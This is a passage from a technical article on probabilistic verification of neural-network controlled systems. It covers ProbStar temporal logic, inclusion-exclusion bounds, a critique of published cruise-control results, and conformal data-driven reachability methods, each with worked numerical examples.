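| Formula | When it holds at step t | S(φ, t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| μ | pᵀx(t) ≤ q | All α in the trace with (pᵀV_t)α ≤ q − pᵀc_t |
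| ¬μ | pᵀx(t) > q | The same with > in place of ≤ |
| φ ∧ ψ | Both hold | S(φ, t) ∩ S(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | At least one holds | S(φ, t) ∪ S(ψ, t) |
| ○φ | φ holds at the next step | S(φ, t+1) |
| □[a,b] φ | φ holds at every step from t+a to t+b | The intersection of S(φ, t+a), …, S(φ, t+b) |
| ◇[a,b] φ | φ holds at some step from t+a to t+b | The union of the same sets |

The table has a rule for negating an inequality but none for negating a larger formula, so every "not" must first be moved inwards until it stands directly in front of an inequality. This turns ¬□φ into ◇¬φ and ¬(φ ∧ ψ) into ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ. STL's "until" operator needs no rule of its own, because over a bounded number of steps it is equivalent to a combination of □ and ◇.

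Tran's definition of □[t₁,t₂] covers steps t₁ to t₂ rather than t + t₁ to t + t₂, where t is the current step. This works for an outermost operator at step 0, but not for a nested one. Under this definition, the inner interval in the car formula would always cover steps 0 to 5, and the probability would be the same for every T. Tran's figures do change with T, so the software evidently counts from the current step.

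The intersections are between sets of α values, not sets of states. The ego car's possible positions at steps 3 and 40 may not overlap, even though every run passes through both sets. Each α identifies a whole run, so "too close at step 3 and at step 40" can be written as two linear inequalities on the same α.

When traces share early steps, each trace must be evaluated at every step with the constraints of its last set. The traces then cover disjoint sets of α, so their probabilities can be added. Suppose a branch splits in two after step 20, giving two traces with the same sets X₀ to X₂₀. If each trace used the constraints of X₂₀ to evaluate step 20, both would contain all the runs that violate a rule at that step, and adding the traces' probabilities would count those runs twice. In the loop from the previous section that splits at every step, a violation at step 0 would be counted 1,024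 times after ten steps.

### Abstract and computable normal forms

Tran and colleagues evaluate a formula in two stages. The first rewrites it as a list of alternatives, joined by "or", in which each alternative is a list of inequalities joined by "and". Logicians call this disjunctive normal form. For example, ◇[0,2](close ∧ ○close) becomes

(close₀ ∧ close₁) ∨ (close₁ ∧ close₂) ∨ (close₂ ∧ close₃),

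where close₁ means that the cars are too close at step 1. This is the abstract disjunctive normal form. It depends only on the formula, so the same one works for every trace.

The second stage substitutes the reachable sets into each alternative. On a given trace, close₁ stands for x_lead − x_ego − 1.4v_ego ≤ 10 at step 1, which is one linear inequality on α. Each alternative therefore becomes a list of such inequalities, which together with the trace's constraints defines a ProbStar. The result is the computable disjunctive normal form, a union S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ ⋯ ∪ S_n of ProbStars.

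The number of alternatives depends heavily on the order of the operators. Tran's formula has T + 1 alternatives, one for each step at which the six close steps can start. The recovery requirement reverses the order, putting "eventually" inside "always". For every step from 0 to T, the cars must be apart at one of six steps, so multiplying out gives 6^(T+1) alternatives, or about 363 million for T = 10.

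It is far easier to compute the probability of the negation, which has 11 alternatives, and subtract it from the input probability. Subtracting it from 1 would count every initial state outside the box as a success. In general, "always eventually" formulas require much less computation when evaluated through their negation.

### The probability of a union

The sets S₁ to S_n on one trace can overlap, because a run may satisfy a formula in several ways. Cars that stay too close for seven steps satisfy two alternatives of Tran's formula. Adding the probabilities would count such a run twice. The inclusion-exclusion formula corrects for this:

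P(S₁ ∪ ⋯ ∪ S_n) = Σ P(Sᵢ) − Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ) + Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ ∩ Sₖ) − ⋯,

with i < j < k, so that each combination appears once. To see why it works, take an α that lies in exactly m of the sets, with m at least 1. It appears in m single terms, in C(m,2) pairs, in C(m,3) triples and so on, so its total count is

m − C(m,2) + C(m,3) − ⋯ = 1 − (1 − 1)^m = 1.

Every intersection of ProbStars on the same trace is also a polytope in α, so each term is a Gaussian integral over a polytope. For n sets, there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, one for each non-empty subset.

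Two bounds on the probability of the union avoid most of these integrals. The union contains each of the sets, so its probability is at least that of the most likely set, which is the lower bound Tran gives. Its probability is also at most the sum of the sets' individual probabilities.

For a small example, let α be standard normal. Suppose the distance between two cars starts 2 metres above the safe distance and shrinks by α metres per step. The formula ◇[1,2] close then has two alternatives. The cars are too close at step 1 if α ≥ 2, which has probability 0.023, and at step 2 if α ≥ 1, which has probability 0.159. The first set lies inside the second, so the intersection is α ≥ 2 and inclusion-exclusion gives

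0.159 + 0.023 − 0.023 = 0.159.

The largest term is exact here, and the sum, 0.181, is 14% too high. (Tran's second sum runs over all j ≠ i. Read literally, this would subtract the pair twice and give 0.136.)

Suppose instead that a car ends up α metres to the left of the centre of its lane and leaves the lane if it is off by a metre or more. The alternatives are α ≥ 1 and α ≤ −1. They can't both hold, so the probability is 0.159 + 0.159 ≈ 0.317. This time the sum is exact, and the largest term is only half the probability.

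With n alternatives, the sum is at most n times the largest term, so each bound is off by at most a factor of n. But when T = 30, that factor is 31.

Tran's exact formula needs up to 2,047 integrals per trace for T = 10 and about 2.1 billion for T = 30. The integrals are also only estimates, and inclusion-exclusion can magnify their errors. Suppose the cars get too close at the very start and nearly always stay too close until the end. All 11 alternatives for T = 10 then have almost the same probability, and so do all their intersections. If each of the 2,047 integrals had an independent error of 1%, the final result would typically be off by about 45%.

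For this formula, grouping runs by the step at which the cars become too close avoids nearly all the terms. Let B_t be the set of runs in which the cars are apart at step t − 1 and too close from step t to step t + 5. B₀ has only the second condition. Every run that satisfies the formula belongs to at least one of these sets, and each set is still a polytope. A run can belong to two of them only if it has two separate episodes, which must start at least seven steps apart. For T = 10, this leaves 11 single terms and 10 pairs, or 21 integrals instead of 2,047. For T = 30, the count drops from 2.1 billion to 2,036.

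### The cruise control results

Tran and colleagues tested ProbStarTL against NeuroSymbolic, Hashemi and colleagues' method, which unrolls the controller and the plant into one long network. NeuroSymbolic uses a number called robustness to measure how well a run satisfies an STL formula. For a single inequality, such as "distance minus safe distance ≥ 0", the robustness is the value of the left-hand side, here in metres. "And" and "always" take the smallest robustness of their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

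The test uses a recovery requirement from Hashemi and colleagues' paper. With D for the distance between the cars and v for the ego car's speed, it is

□[0,50] ( D < 10 + 1.4v → ◇[0,3] D > 12 + 1.4v ).

If the cars get too close, the distance must exceed the safe distance by more than 2 metres within three steps.

| Time steps | Probability, ProbStarTL | Time (s) | Robustness, NeuroSymbolic (m) | Time (s) |
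| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 76 |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 137 |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29 | 24.1 to 44.3 | 357 |

NeuroSymbolic finds a robustness of at least 24 metres for every initial state in the box, so the controller satisfies the requirement with probability 1 given that the initial state is in the box. The satisfaction probability of 0.9512 must then equal the input probability, and the remaining 0.0488 is the Gaussian mass outside the box, not the controller's failure rate. The box has four uncertain values, and if its edges are 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, its probability is 0.98758⁴ = 0.9512, which matches the reported value.

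The robustness values are also easy to check. The cars start at least 79 metres apart and the lead car is at first at least 1.8 metres per second faster, so after one step the distance is at least 79.18 metres. The safe distance at 30.2 metres per second is 52.28 metres, which leaves a margin of 26.90 metres. The same calculation for the largest starting distance gives a margin of 48.22 metres. For horizons up to 30 steps, the margin is therefore smallest at the start, before the lead car's braking has had much effect, so the first three rows agree.

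The two methods reach the same verdict, and ProbStarTL is 8 to 15 times as fast. But the comparison is a weak test of the probabilities. When every run satisfies the requirement, the answer is the input probability, so an error in the inclusion-exclusion step or in the integral of a small violating region might not show up.

Much of the speed difference probably comes from the way NeuroSymbolic handles the formula. It turns the formula into extra ReLU layers, using the identity

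min(x, y) = ½ [ R(x + y) − R(−x − y) − R(x − y) − R(y − x) ],

where R is the ReLU function. The last two ReLUs split a branch whenever either x or y could be the smaller of the two. Suppose the margin is 30 metres at one step and somewhere between 29 and 31 metres at the next. NeuroSymbolic has to split the branch there, although the cars are far apart in both cases. ProbStarTL only needs to know on which side of an inequality each run falls, so it wouldn't split. NeuroSymbolic also copies every earlier state through all the remaining layers, because the formula needs the whole run at the end.

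Someone who only needs to know whether the specification holds may not need either exact method. Hashemi and colleagues also ran NeuroSymbolic with the triangle relaxation in place of splitting. On a linear version of the cruise control plant with a smaller controller, this cut the time from 139 seconds to 5.5 and hardly changed the robustness range, which went from 17.09 to 38.96 metres with splitting to 17.09 to 38.97 metres with the relaxation. Tran and colleagues don't state which version of NeuroSymbolic they timed.

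### Robustness and probability answer different questions

Robustness is a distance that measures how large an error a run could tolerate before the verdict changed. Its range over all initial states includes the best and worst cases, but robustness involves no distribution over those states, so it can't show how common the worst case is. A probability doesn't reflect the size of a violation, because a run that breaks the rule by a centimetre counts as much as one that ends in a crash.

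In the earlier example of the shrinking distance, suppose α is limited to the interval from −3 to 3 and the cars must stay apart at steps 1 and 2. The robustness of a run is the smaller of 2 − α and 2 − 2α. Over all runs it ranges from −4 to 5 metres, so violations are possible and can be as large as 4 metres. The probability of a violation is 0.157. Measuring distances in feet would multiply the robustness by 3.3 but would not change the probability. If the standard deviation of α were halved and the limits kept the same, the probability would fall to 0.023 and the robustness range would still be −4 to 5 metres.

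In the cruise control test, the probability is as high as it can get once every run in the box satisfies the requirement. Beyond that point, it can't distinguish a controller with a margin of 24 metres from one with a margin of a centimetre.

ProbStars could provide both kinds of information. For a formula with every "not" moved inwards, a run has robustness at least r exactly when it satisfies the formula with each inequality tightened by r. In the example, a margin of at least 1 metre requires 2 − α ≥ 1 and 2 − 2α ≥ 1, which together mean α ≤ 0.5. The probability of this within the limits is 0.690. Repeating the calculation for several values of r gives the distribution of robustness. Each value requires new integrals, but the reachable sets stay the same.

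### A probability that falls as the horizon grows

Tran evaluates the formula ◇[0,T](close ∧ □[0,5] close) on the cruise control system for three horizons:

| T | Bounds on the probability |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 to 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 to 0.0125 |

These values can't come from the standard initial ranges and the controller in the test above. With those, the gap between the cars always exceeds the safe distance by at least 24 metres, so the probability would be zero. Tran doesn't list the initial set.

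The third row conflicts with the second, whatever the set was. Any run with six close steps in a row starting by step 20 also has them starting by step 30, so if the distribution and the controller are the same, the probability for T = 30 must be at least 0.01902, the value for T = 20. The reported upper bound is 0.0125, which is too low by at least 0.0065, about a third of the T = 20 value.

One possible cause is that the trace ends too early. Under Hashemi and colleagues' rule for nested operators, the horizons add, so checking the formula requires T + 5 steps. If the trace stops at step T, the inner interval has no data for its last steps. A program might then check only the steps that exist, which at step T is just one. Cars that are too close at the last step would satisfy the formula even if they separated immediately afterwards.

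This kind of clipping can make the probability fall. Shorten the inner interval to □[0,1] and suppose that the cars are too close at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3 when a standard normal α is at least 3, 1, 2 and 3 respectively:

| T | Full interval | Clipped at step T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 0.0228 | 0.1587 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0228 |

The probability never falls when the full interval is used. With clipping, the value for T = 1 includes every run that is too close at step 1, whether or not it is still too close at step 2. At T = 2, the program can use the data from step 2 to exclude most of those runs. The clipped values follow the same pattern as Tran's figures, with a tiny value, then a large one, then a smaller one.

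Clipping could explain the cruise control figures only if runs with a total probability of at least 0.0065 are too close at step 20 but move apart before completing six close steps. That is plausible because braking also shortens the safe distance. A car braking at 3 m/s² lowers its safe distance by 0.42 metres per step. If it is approaching the lead car at 2 metres per second, the gap shrinks by only 0.2 metres per step, so a gap half a metre below the safe distance becomes safe again in about three steps. If clipping is the cause, the value for T = 20 is wrong. Any run that satisfies the formula for T = 20 without clipping completes its six close steps by step 25, so it also counts on a trace that ends at step 30. The correct probability for T = 20 would then be at most 0.0125.

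A program that instead rejected every incomplete interval would not produce a fall, because the formula would effectively cover starting steps up to T − 5, and a longer horizon could still only add runs.

Dropped branches are a less convincing explanation. The filtered analysis discards more mass on a longer trace, which can lower the lower bound but not a correct upper bound. The interval for T = 30 is only 0.0004 wide, so the discarded mass could be at most 0.0004, a sixteenth of what is missing. Dropped branches could explain the fall only if the program left most of their mass out of the upper bound. Using the largest term as a lower bound can also lower that bound when branches split, since the largest piece gets smaller, but not a valid upper bound.

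Integration errors are also possible. They are the most likely reason the 2025 filtered interval for rule P3 on ACAS Xu missed the true value by almost four times its width. For them to be the cause here, the estimates would have to be off by a third in total, on an event that isn't especially rare.

A small simulation could identify the cause. In 10,000 random runs of 35 steps, a probability of 0.019 would give about 190 successes and a probability of 0.0123 about 123, with a typical random error of 11 to 14. Each run can be scored twice, once with the full inner interval and once with the interval clipped at step T. If the clipped scores match Tran's figures and the full scores don't, the cause is how the end of the trace is handled.

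## Conformal and data-driven variants

The analyses so far assume that the network, the plant and the Gaussian distribution are known. An engineer may have only samples, such as camera frames, flight logs or runs of a simulator whose code is hidden. One approach keeps the Gaussian and estimates the current state from sensor data while the system runs. Another uses conformal inference, a statistical method that ranks measured errors and needs no formula for their distribution.

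### ProbStars from camera data

In 2024, Pramanik, Choi and colleagues described a safety monitor of the first type in *Perception-based Runtime Monitoring and Verification for Human-Robot Construction Systems*. In their simulation, a small wheeled robot delivers materials in an apartment under construction while workers walk around it.

A neural network detects workers in the camera image. The program then projects the camera's depth points onto the floor, groups them into clusters and uses a cluster's average as the worker's position. A Kalman filter, which combines a motion model with noisy measurements, predicts the next six positions. When the robot comes within 1.25 metres of a worker, the program builds a ProbStar for each and computes a collision probability for each of the six steps.

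Pramanik and colleagues assume the Gaussian rather than fitting it to data. Every predicate variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with limits at ±4.5. For three variables, these limits leave out about 0.002% of the probability. They base the generators on the size of the bodies, using 1.79 metres for the worker's width and depth. Read literally, this gives the worker's position a standard deviation of 1.79 metres. The Kalman predictions have a far smaller measured error, reported as 0.20 to 0.27 metres in the table of test runs and 0.08 metres in another passage.

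The probability of contact depends largely on the standard deviation chosen for the prediction error. If the predicted gap between robot and worker is half a metre and the error along the line between them is Gaussian, the probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a standard deviation of 0.08 metres, 0.019 with 0.24 metres and 0.39 with 1.79 metres.

The motion models are simple. The robot's next position depends on the cosine and sine of its heading, which would make the step nonlinear, so the program fixes the heading at its current value. The robot's ProbStar then slides forward without changing size or shape. For the worker, the published algorithm uses the map

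x ↦ (I − KM)x + Kz,

where z is the measured position, M picks the position out of the state, and K is the filter's gain. This is the step in which a Kalman filter corrects its estimate after a measurement, not the step in which it predicts motion. Applying it six times with the same z pulls the worker's set towards the last measured position. With a gain of 0.5, the spread in position would shrink to 1.6% of its initial value, although a worker's position should become less certain further ahead. Unless the program does more than the published algorithm, its later collision probabilities are doubtful.

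In one encounter with a worker, the computed collision probability rises from 0.9% at the first step to 96.8% at the sixth. Pramanik and colleagues don't compare these probabilities with how often the robot collides when it continues. The timing results are more convincing. Reachability and collision checking take 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 0.22 for detecting people and 0.30 for locating them, so ProbStars are fast enough here to run alongside the camera.

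Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Brown and co-workers obtain a vehicle's linear motion model from LiDAR or camera data alone. Tran's group had not yet fully integrated either monitor into StarV.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) instead uses data to set the size of the uncertain region. It predicts a sphere for each human joint and sets the radius by conformal inference. To cover a forearm, for example, it joins the regions at the elbow and wrist, using the larger of the two radii plus an allowance for the forearm's thickness. A formal safety controller can then keep the robot out of that region.

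### Measuring the error of a surrogate

Conformal inference can also produce a reachable set for a system nobody has equations for. Write f for the unknown system and suppose its inputs, such as initial states, come from a fixed distribution on a bounded set. The method has four steps:

1. Run f on random inputs and train a small ReLU network g, the surrogate, to imitate it.
2. Compute the set of all outputs that g can produce on the input set, using ordinary star sets.
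3. Run f on m new random inputs and record the error on each. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, R₁ to R_m.
4. Enlarge the surrogate's set in every direction by the ℓ-th smallest error, R_ℓ.

If the surrogate's output lies between 10 and 20 metres and R_ℓ is 0.3 metres, the enlarged set runs from 9.7 to 20.3 metres. A new output of f can fall outside this set only if the surrogate's error on that input exceeds R_ℓ. The m inputs in the third step must be new, because a network usually makes smaller errors on its training samples.

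When f has many outputs, the method still needs one number per sample. It takes the largest weighted error,

R = max( a₁|e₁|, …, a_n|e_n| ),

where eⱼ is the error in output j and aⱼ is a positive weight. The enlargement is then a box with half-width R_ℓ/aⱼ in direction j. The weights prevent an output with large errors, such as a position far in the future, from inflating the limits on all the others.

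Adding the box to a star gives another star, with n extra predicate variables that range from −1 to 1. Like the variables introduced by the triangle relaxation, these have bounds but no distribution. The probability in the guarantee comes from the ranking in the third step.

### The guarantee has two levels

The enlarged set depends on the m samples, which may by chance be unusually easy and make the set too small. The conformal guarantee therefore has a coverage level, 1 − ε, and a confidence that the set achieves that level.

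Let t be the error that a new sample exceeds with probability exactly ε. The enlargement is too small if R_ℓ < t, which means that at least ℓ of the m errors lie below t and at most m − ℓ lie above it. If the samples are independent, each error lies above t with probability ε, so the number above t has a binomial distribution:

P( coverage is below 1 − ε ) = Σₖ C(m,k) εᵏ (1 − ε)^(m−k), for k from 0 to m − ℓ.

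The confidence is one minus this sum. The derivation assumes that errors have a continuous distribution, but ties can only raise the coverage.

With m = 8,000, ℓ = 7,999 and ε = 0.001, the sum has two terms:

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ = 0.00033 + 0.00268 = 0.0030.

The confidence is therefore 0.997. At that confidence, the enlarged set contains at least 99.9% of outputs.

The required number of samples m is proportional to 1/ε. In the calculation above, an average of mε = 8 errors exceed t, so seeing at most one is unlikely. For ε = 10⁻⁵, the same average requires m = 800,000. Using the largest error instead of the second largest lowers m to about 580,000, but the size of the set then depends on a single extreme sample.

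Many conformal methods give a weaker, "marginal" guarantee. A new error is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so it is at most R_ℓ with probability ℓ/(m + 1). Choosing ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ makes this at least 1 − ε, but only on average over possible calibration sets. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, calculate that with 100 samples and a target of 95%, the coverage of the computed set is below the target with probability 43.6%. In the example with 8,000 samples, the marginal rule gives ℓ = 7,993, and this probability is about 45%.

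### From simulated runs to real ones

Several newer methods build on *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024), which treats a whole run as the output of f. The surrogate maps the initial state directly to the states at steps 1 to K, and the NNV toolbox computes the surrogate's star sets. The method needs no separate predicate variables for noise during the run, because the surrogate's error includes the effect of that noise.

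Scoring each run by its largest weighted error greatly reduces the number of samples needed. An earlier method calibrated every state variable at every time step separately and then added up the failure probabilities. A run with 12 state variables and 50 steps has 600 components, so an overall ε of 0.05 leaves 0.000083 for each. The marginal rule then needs at least 11,999 samples, compared with 19 for a single score that covers the whole run.

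Because R_ℓ comes from the upper end of the ranking, Hashemi and colleagues also change the training to minimise a high quantile of the error, and they learn the weights aⱼ at the same time. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error, which can leave a few runs with very large errors.

Their main concern is that the simulator may not match reality, so they measure the distance between the simulated and real error distributions. With total variation distance, a shift of at most τ means that no event's probability changes by more than τ. A set that contains a fraction 1 − ε + τ of simulated errors therefore contains at least 1 − ε of real ones. For 10,000 samples, 95% coverage and a shift of 0.03, the marginal rule uses the 9,802nd smallest simulated error instead of the 9,501st.

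If τ ≥ ε, no finite enlargement works. A shift of 5% between the simulated and real errors rules out a 95% guarantee, and a 99.9% guarantee requires a shift below 0.1%. The user has to supply τ, and if the value is too low, the guarantee is invalid and the calculation doesn't show it. Anyone with enough real runs to establish such a small shift could probably rank the errors on those runs directly.

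Independence also matters, and 8,000 consecutive video frames aren't 8,000 independent samples, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. High average coverage also doesn't imply high coverage in every situation. If 1% of runs take place at night, a set with 99.9% coverage overall may fail in 10% of night runs. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses a related problem by letting the perception-error bounds depend on the system's state.

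### Tighter sets for long runs

A surrogate that predicts a long trajectory at once has many outputs and tends to be large. Exact star analysis may then take too long, and faster methods produce reachable sets that are too large. Predicting one step at a time and feeding each result back in would keep the network small, but the prediction errors accumulate.

*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) splits the run into segments and trains a separate small network for each. Every network starts from the initial state, so a mistake in the first segment doesn't carry over to the next, and each network is small enough to analyze more tightly.

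They also choose the directions of the error box with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Suppose two errors are nearly equal, so that the pair lies within 1 of zero along the diagonal and within 0.1 across it. A box tilted along the diagonal then has an area of 0.4, compared with 2.42 for an upright box. The case studies include a quadcopter with 12 state variables and a car powertrain with 27. The guarantee is still marginal and uses the same correction for distribution shift as the 2024 method.

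### Image networks with hundreds of thousands of outputs

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to segmentation networks, which label every pixel in an image. For each pixel, the network computes a score for each label and selects the label with the highest score, so a 512 × 512 image with two labels has 524,288 scores.

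Certifying each pixel separately gives no useful bound for an image this large. If each certificate could fail with probability 0.001, the failure probabilities of 262,144 pixels would sum to about 262, and a bound above 1 is uninformative. Using one score for the whole image avoids this sum, just as using one score for a whole run avoids summing over its steps. The guarantee here has both levels.

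Training a surrogate becomes the bottleneck. In tests with higher-dimensional changes to the image, the earlier version with a small ReLU surrogate failed because NNV ran out of time or memory. The replacement needs no training and no star analysis of a network. It collects outputs of the original network and forms their convex hull. The surrogate is the original network followed by a "clipping block" that maps any output outside the hull back to it, so the surrogate's reachable set is contained in the hull.

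The conformal step measures how far new outputs lie from their clipped versions. New outputs usually fall outside the hull, because a few thousand points in 524,288 dimensions have a hull with no volume, much as three points in ordinary space span only a flat triangle. The method relies on these outputs lying close to the hull. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues tested it on street scenes, lung images and eye scans, and report less conservative results than earlier segmentation methods gave.

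A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score of its original label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. The word "robust" can mislead here, because the guarantee covers only random changes from a chosen distribution, and an attacker may deliberately look for the fraction ε that the set leaves out.

The same limit applies to yes-or-no verification. NNV finished fifth of thirteen tools at VNN-COMP 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. A conformal set can't prove a property in the competition's sense, since a single counterexample refutes it. But the scoring doesn't rule out statistical answers. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so statistical answers would gain points on average if fewer than one in sixteen were wrong.

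### Guarantees that survive a new controller

A company may record flight data with one controller and want to verify another. The new controller will visit different states, so a set calibrated directly on the old states may not cover them. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by calibrating prediction errors.

The surrogate is a linear model with matrices Ã and B̃, fitted by least squares. Its reachable sets are zonotopes, computed for all initial states and commands within given bounds. Each calibration run's score is its largest prediction error over all steps, in units of that error's standard deviation. The final sets contain the whole run with the two-level guarantee, and the number of calibration runs needed doesn't depend on their length. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, 59 runs are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05.

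To see why errors transfer better than states, let the true system be x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), with random noise w. If x̂ is the predicted state and e = x − x̂ the error, subtracting the two equations gives

e(t+1) = Ae(t) + (A − Ã)x̂(t) + (B − B̃)u(t) + w(t).

If the fitted matrices are exact, the two middle terms vanish and the error depends only on the noise, so changing the controller or the initial states doesn't affect it. If the matrices are slightly off, those changes still have some effect. For example, for a single state with A = 0.50 and Ã = 0.48, a predicted state of 1 adds 0.02 to the next error, and a predicted state of 10 adds 0.2.

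Huang and colleagues tested the method on a five-dimensional linear system and a two-dimensional nonlinear one. Average coverage stayed above 99% when they changed the initial states and the controller, while sets that they calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. The method assumes that the noise distribution stays the same, so it wouldn't be reliable for a drone that moves from a sheltered test field to a windy coast.

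### Temporal logic on a sampled set

*pacSTL* extends such guarantees to temporal logic. It starts from reachable sets that contain a whole run with probability at least 1 − ε, at a given confidence. For each inequality in the formula, it finds the lowest and highest robustness on the set at each time step, then combines these ranges by the usual rules for robustness. Any run inside the sets has robustness within the resulting interval, so the original coverage and confidence also hold for the interval.

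The main test uses a quadrotor that must stay below 1.5 metres and, after the first second, above 0.85 metres, while limiting its speed or its rotation. pacSTL uses 1,500 runs to build the sets and another 1,500 to test them, and gives a robustness between 0.035 and 0.131. The whole interval is positive, so the quadrotor violates the formula with probability at most ε = 0.0912, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

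Measuring the robustness of each run directly gives a narrower interval, 0.063 to 0.120, and a lower ε of 0.0222. It takes 6.6 seconds instead of 0.4, mostly to run new simulations. pacSTL can reuse the same sets for any other formula, whereas the direct method starts again. Because the confidence level is so high, ε would be at least 0.0137 with 1,500 test runs even if no run had left the sets. The experiments involve no distribution shift.

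### A set for most outcomes or a probability for one region

If a conformal set doesn't intersect the unsafe region, the violation probability is at most ε, but the method doesn't estimate how likely violations actually are. If the two intersect, even slightly, the method gives no useful upper bound. A ProbStar gives a probability in both cases, but only for the model and Gaussian that the user supplied.

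For a single unsafe region chosen before looking at the data, the conformal set gives no better bound than counting violations among the samples, which needs neither a surrogate nor a star set. Suppose the enlarged set from the example with 8,000 samples avoids the unsafe region. At most one sample had an error above R_ℓ, and all the others produced outputs inside the set. So at most one of the 8,000 outputs was unsafe, and the same binomial formula bounds the violation probability by 0.001 with confidence 0.997.

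The set also lets an engineer choose the unsafe region later, even after seeing the set. Its guarantee concerns the surrogate's errors, which don't depend on any safety rule, so the same confidence of 0.997 applies to every unsafe region at once.

### Combining the two

Conformal inference can bound the surrogate's error while ProbStars compute the surrogate's violation probability. With U again the unsafe region Hy ≤ w, let r be the vector of half-widths of the error box. Write |H| for the matrix H with all its entries made positive. Suppose f(x) is unsafe and the error e = f(x) − g(x) lies in the box. Then

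H g(x) = H f(x) − He ≤ w + |H|r,

because no entry of −He can exceed the corresponding entry of |H|r. The surrogate's output therefore lies in an enlarged unsafe region U⁺, with w + |H|r in place of w. The only other way for f(x) to be unsafe is with an error outside the box, which has probability at most ε. This gives

P( f(x) ∈ U ) ≤ P( g(x) ∈ U⁺ ) + ε,

with the confidence of the conformal guarantee. The same argument gives a lower bound. If U⁻ is the region with w − |H|r, the violation probability is at least P( g(x) ∈ U⁻ ) − ε.

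The first term on the right is an ordinary ProbStar calculation. Only the limits of the unsafe region change, so the branches stay the same. The input distributions are also compatible, since Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh assume in practice that initial states follow a uniform or a truncated Gaussian distribution. The calibration samples must come from the same Gaussian as the ProbStar.

Suppose the two-input network from the worked example is the surrogate for an unknown system, with R_ℓ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. Outputs of at least 2 are unsafe, and the surrogate's violation probability is 0.0653. Enlarging the unsafe region by R_ℓ gives y ≥ 1.9, which the surrogate reaches with probability 0.0755. Adding ε gives an upper bound of 0.0765 on the unknown system's violation probability. Shrinking the unsafe region by R_ℓ gives y ≥ 2.1, which the surrogate reaches with probability 0.0561, and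 subtracting ε gives a lower bound of 0.0551. The conformal set alone, from −0.1 to 4.1, overlaps the unsafe region, so it gives no upper bound.

Counting violations in the same 8,000 runs would again do about as well, giving an upper limit of around 0.073 at the same confidence if the true probability is near 0.065. The combination looks better when runs are scarce. With 59 runs and a largest error of 0.1, it gives a bound of 0.0755 + 0.05 = 0.126 with 95% confidence, while counting four violations in 59 runs would give an upper limit of about 0.15.

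The combined upper bound cannot fall below ε, so it is unsuitable for very rare violations. For a probability near 10⁻⁵, ε would have to be even smaller, which takes millions of runs. The bound is more promising for noisy or nonlinear plants. The noise would enlarge the unsafe region instead of adding predicate variables, so the integrals would keep the dimension of the initial state. But strong noise would make that region large and the bound loose.

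None of the conformal methods above adds ε to a ProbStar probability. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It builds a surrogate of an autonomous driving system in a given traffic scenario and proves safety properties of the surrogate, which then apply to the original system with a probabilistic guarantee. A ProbStar version would also need accurate integrals, and any shift between calibration and deployment would increase the bound by as much as τ, even if the Gaussian for the initial state were correct.
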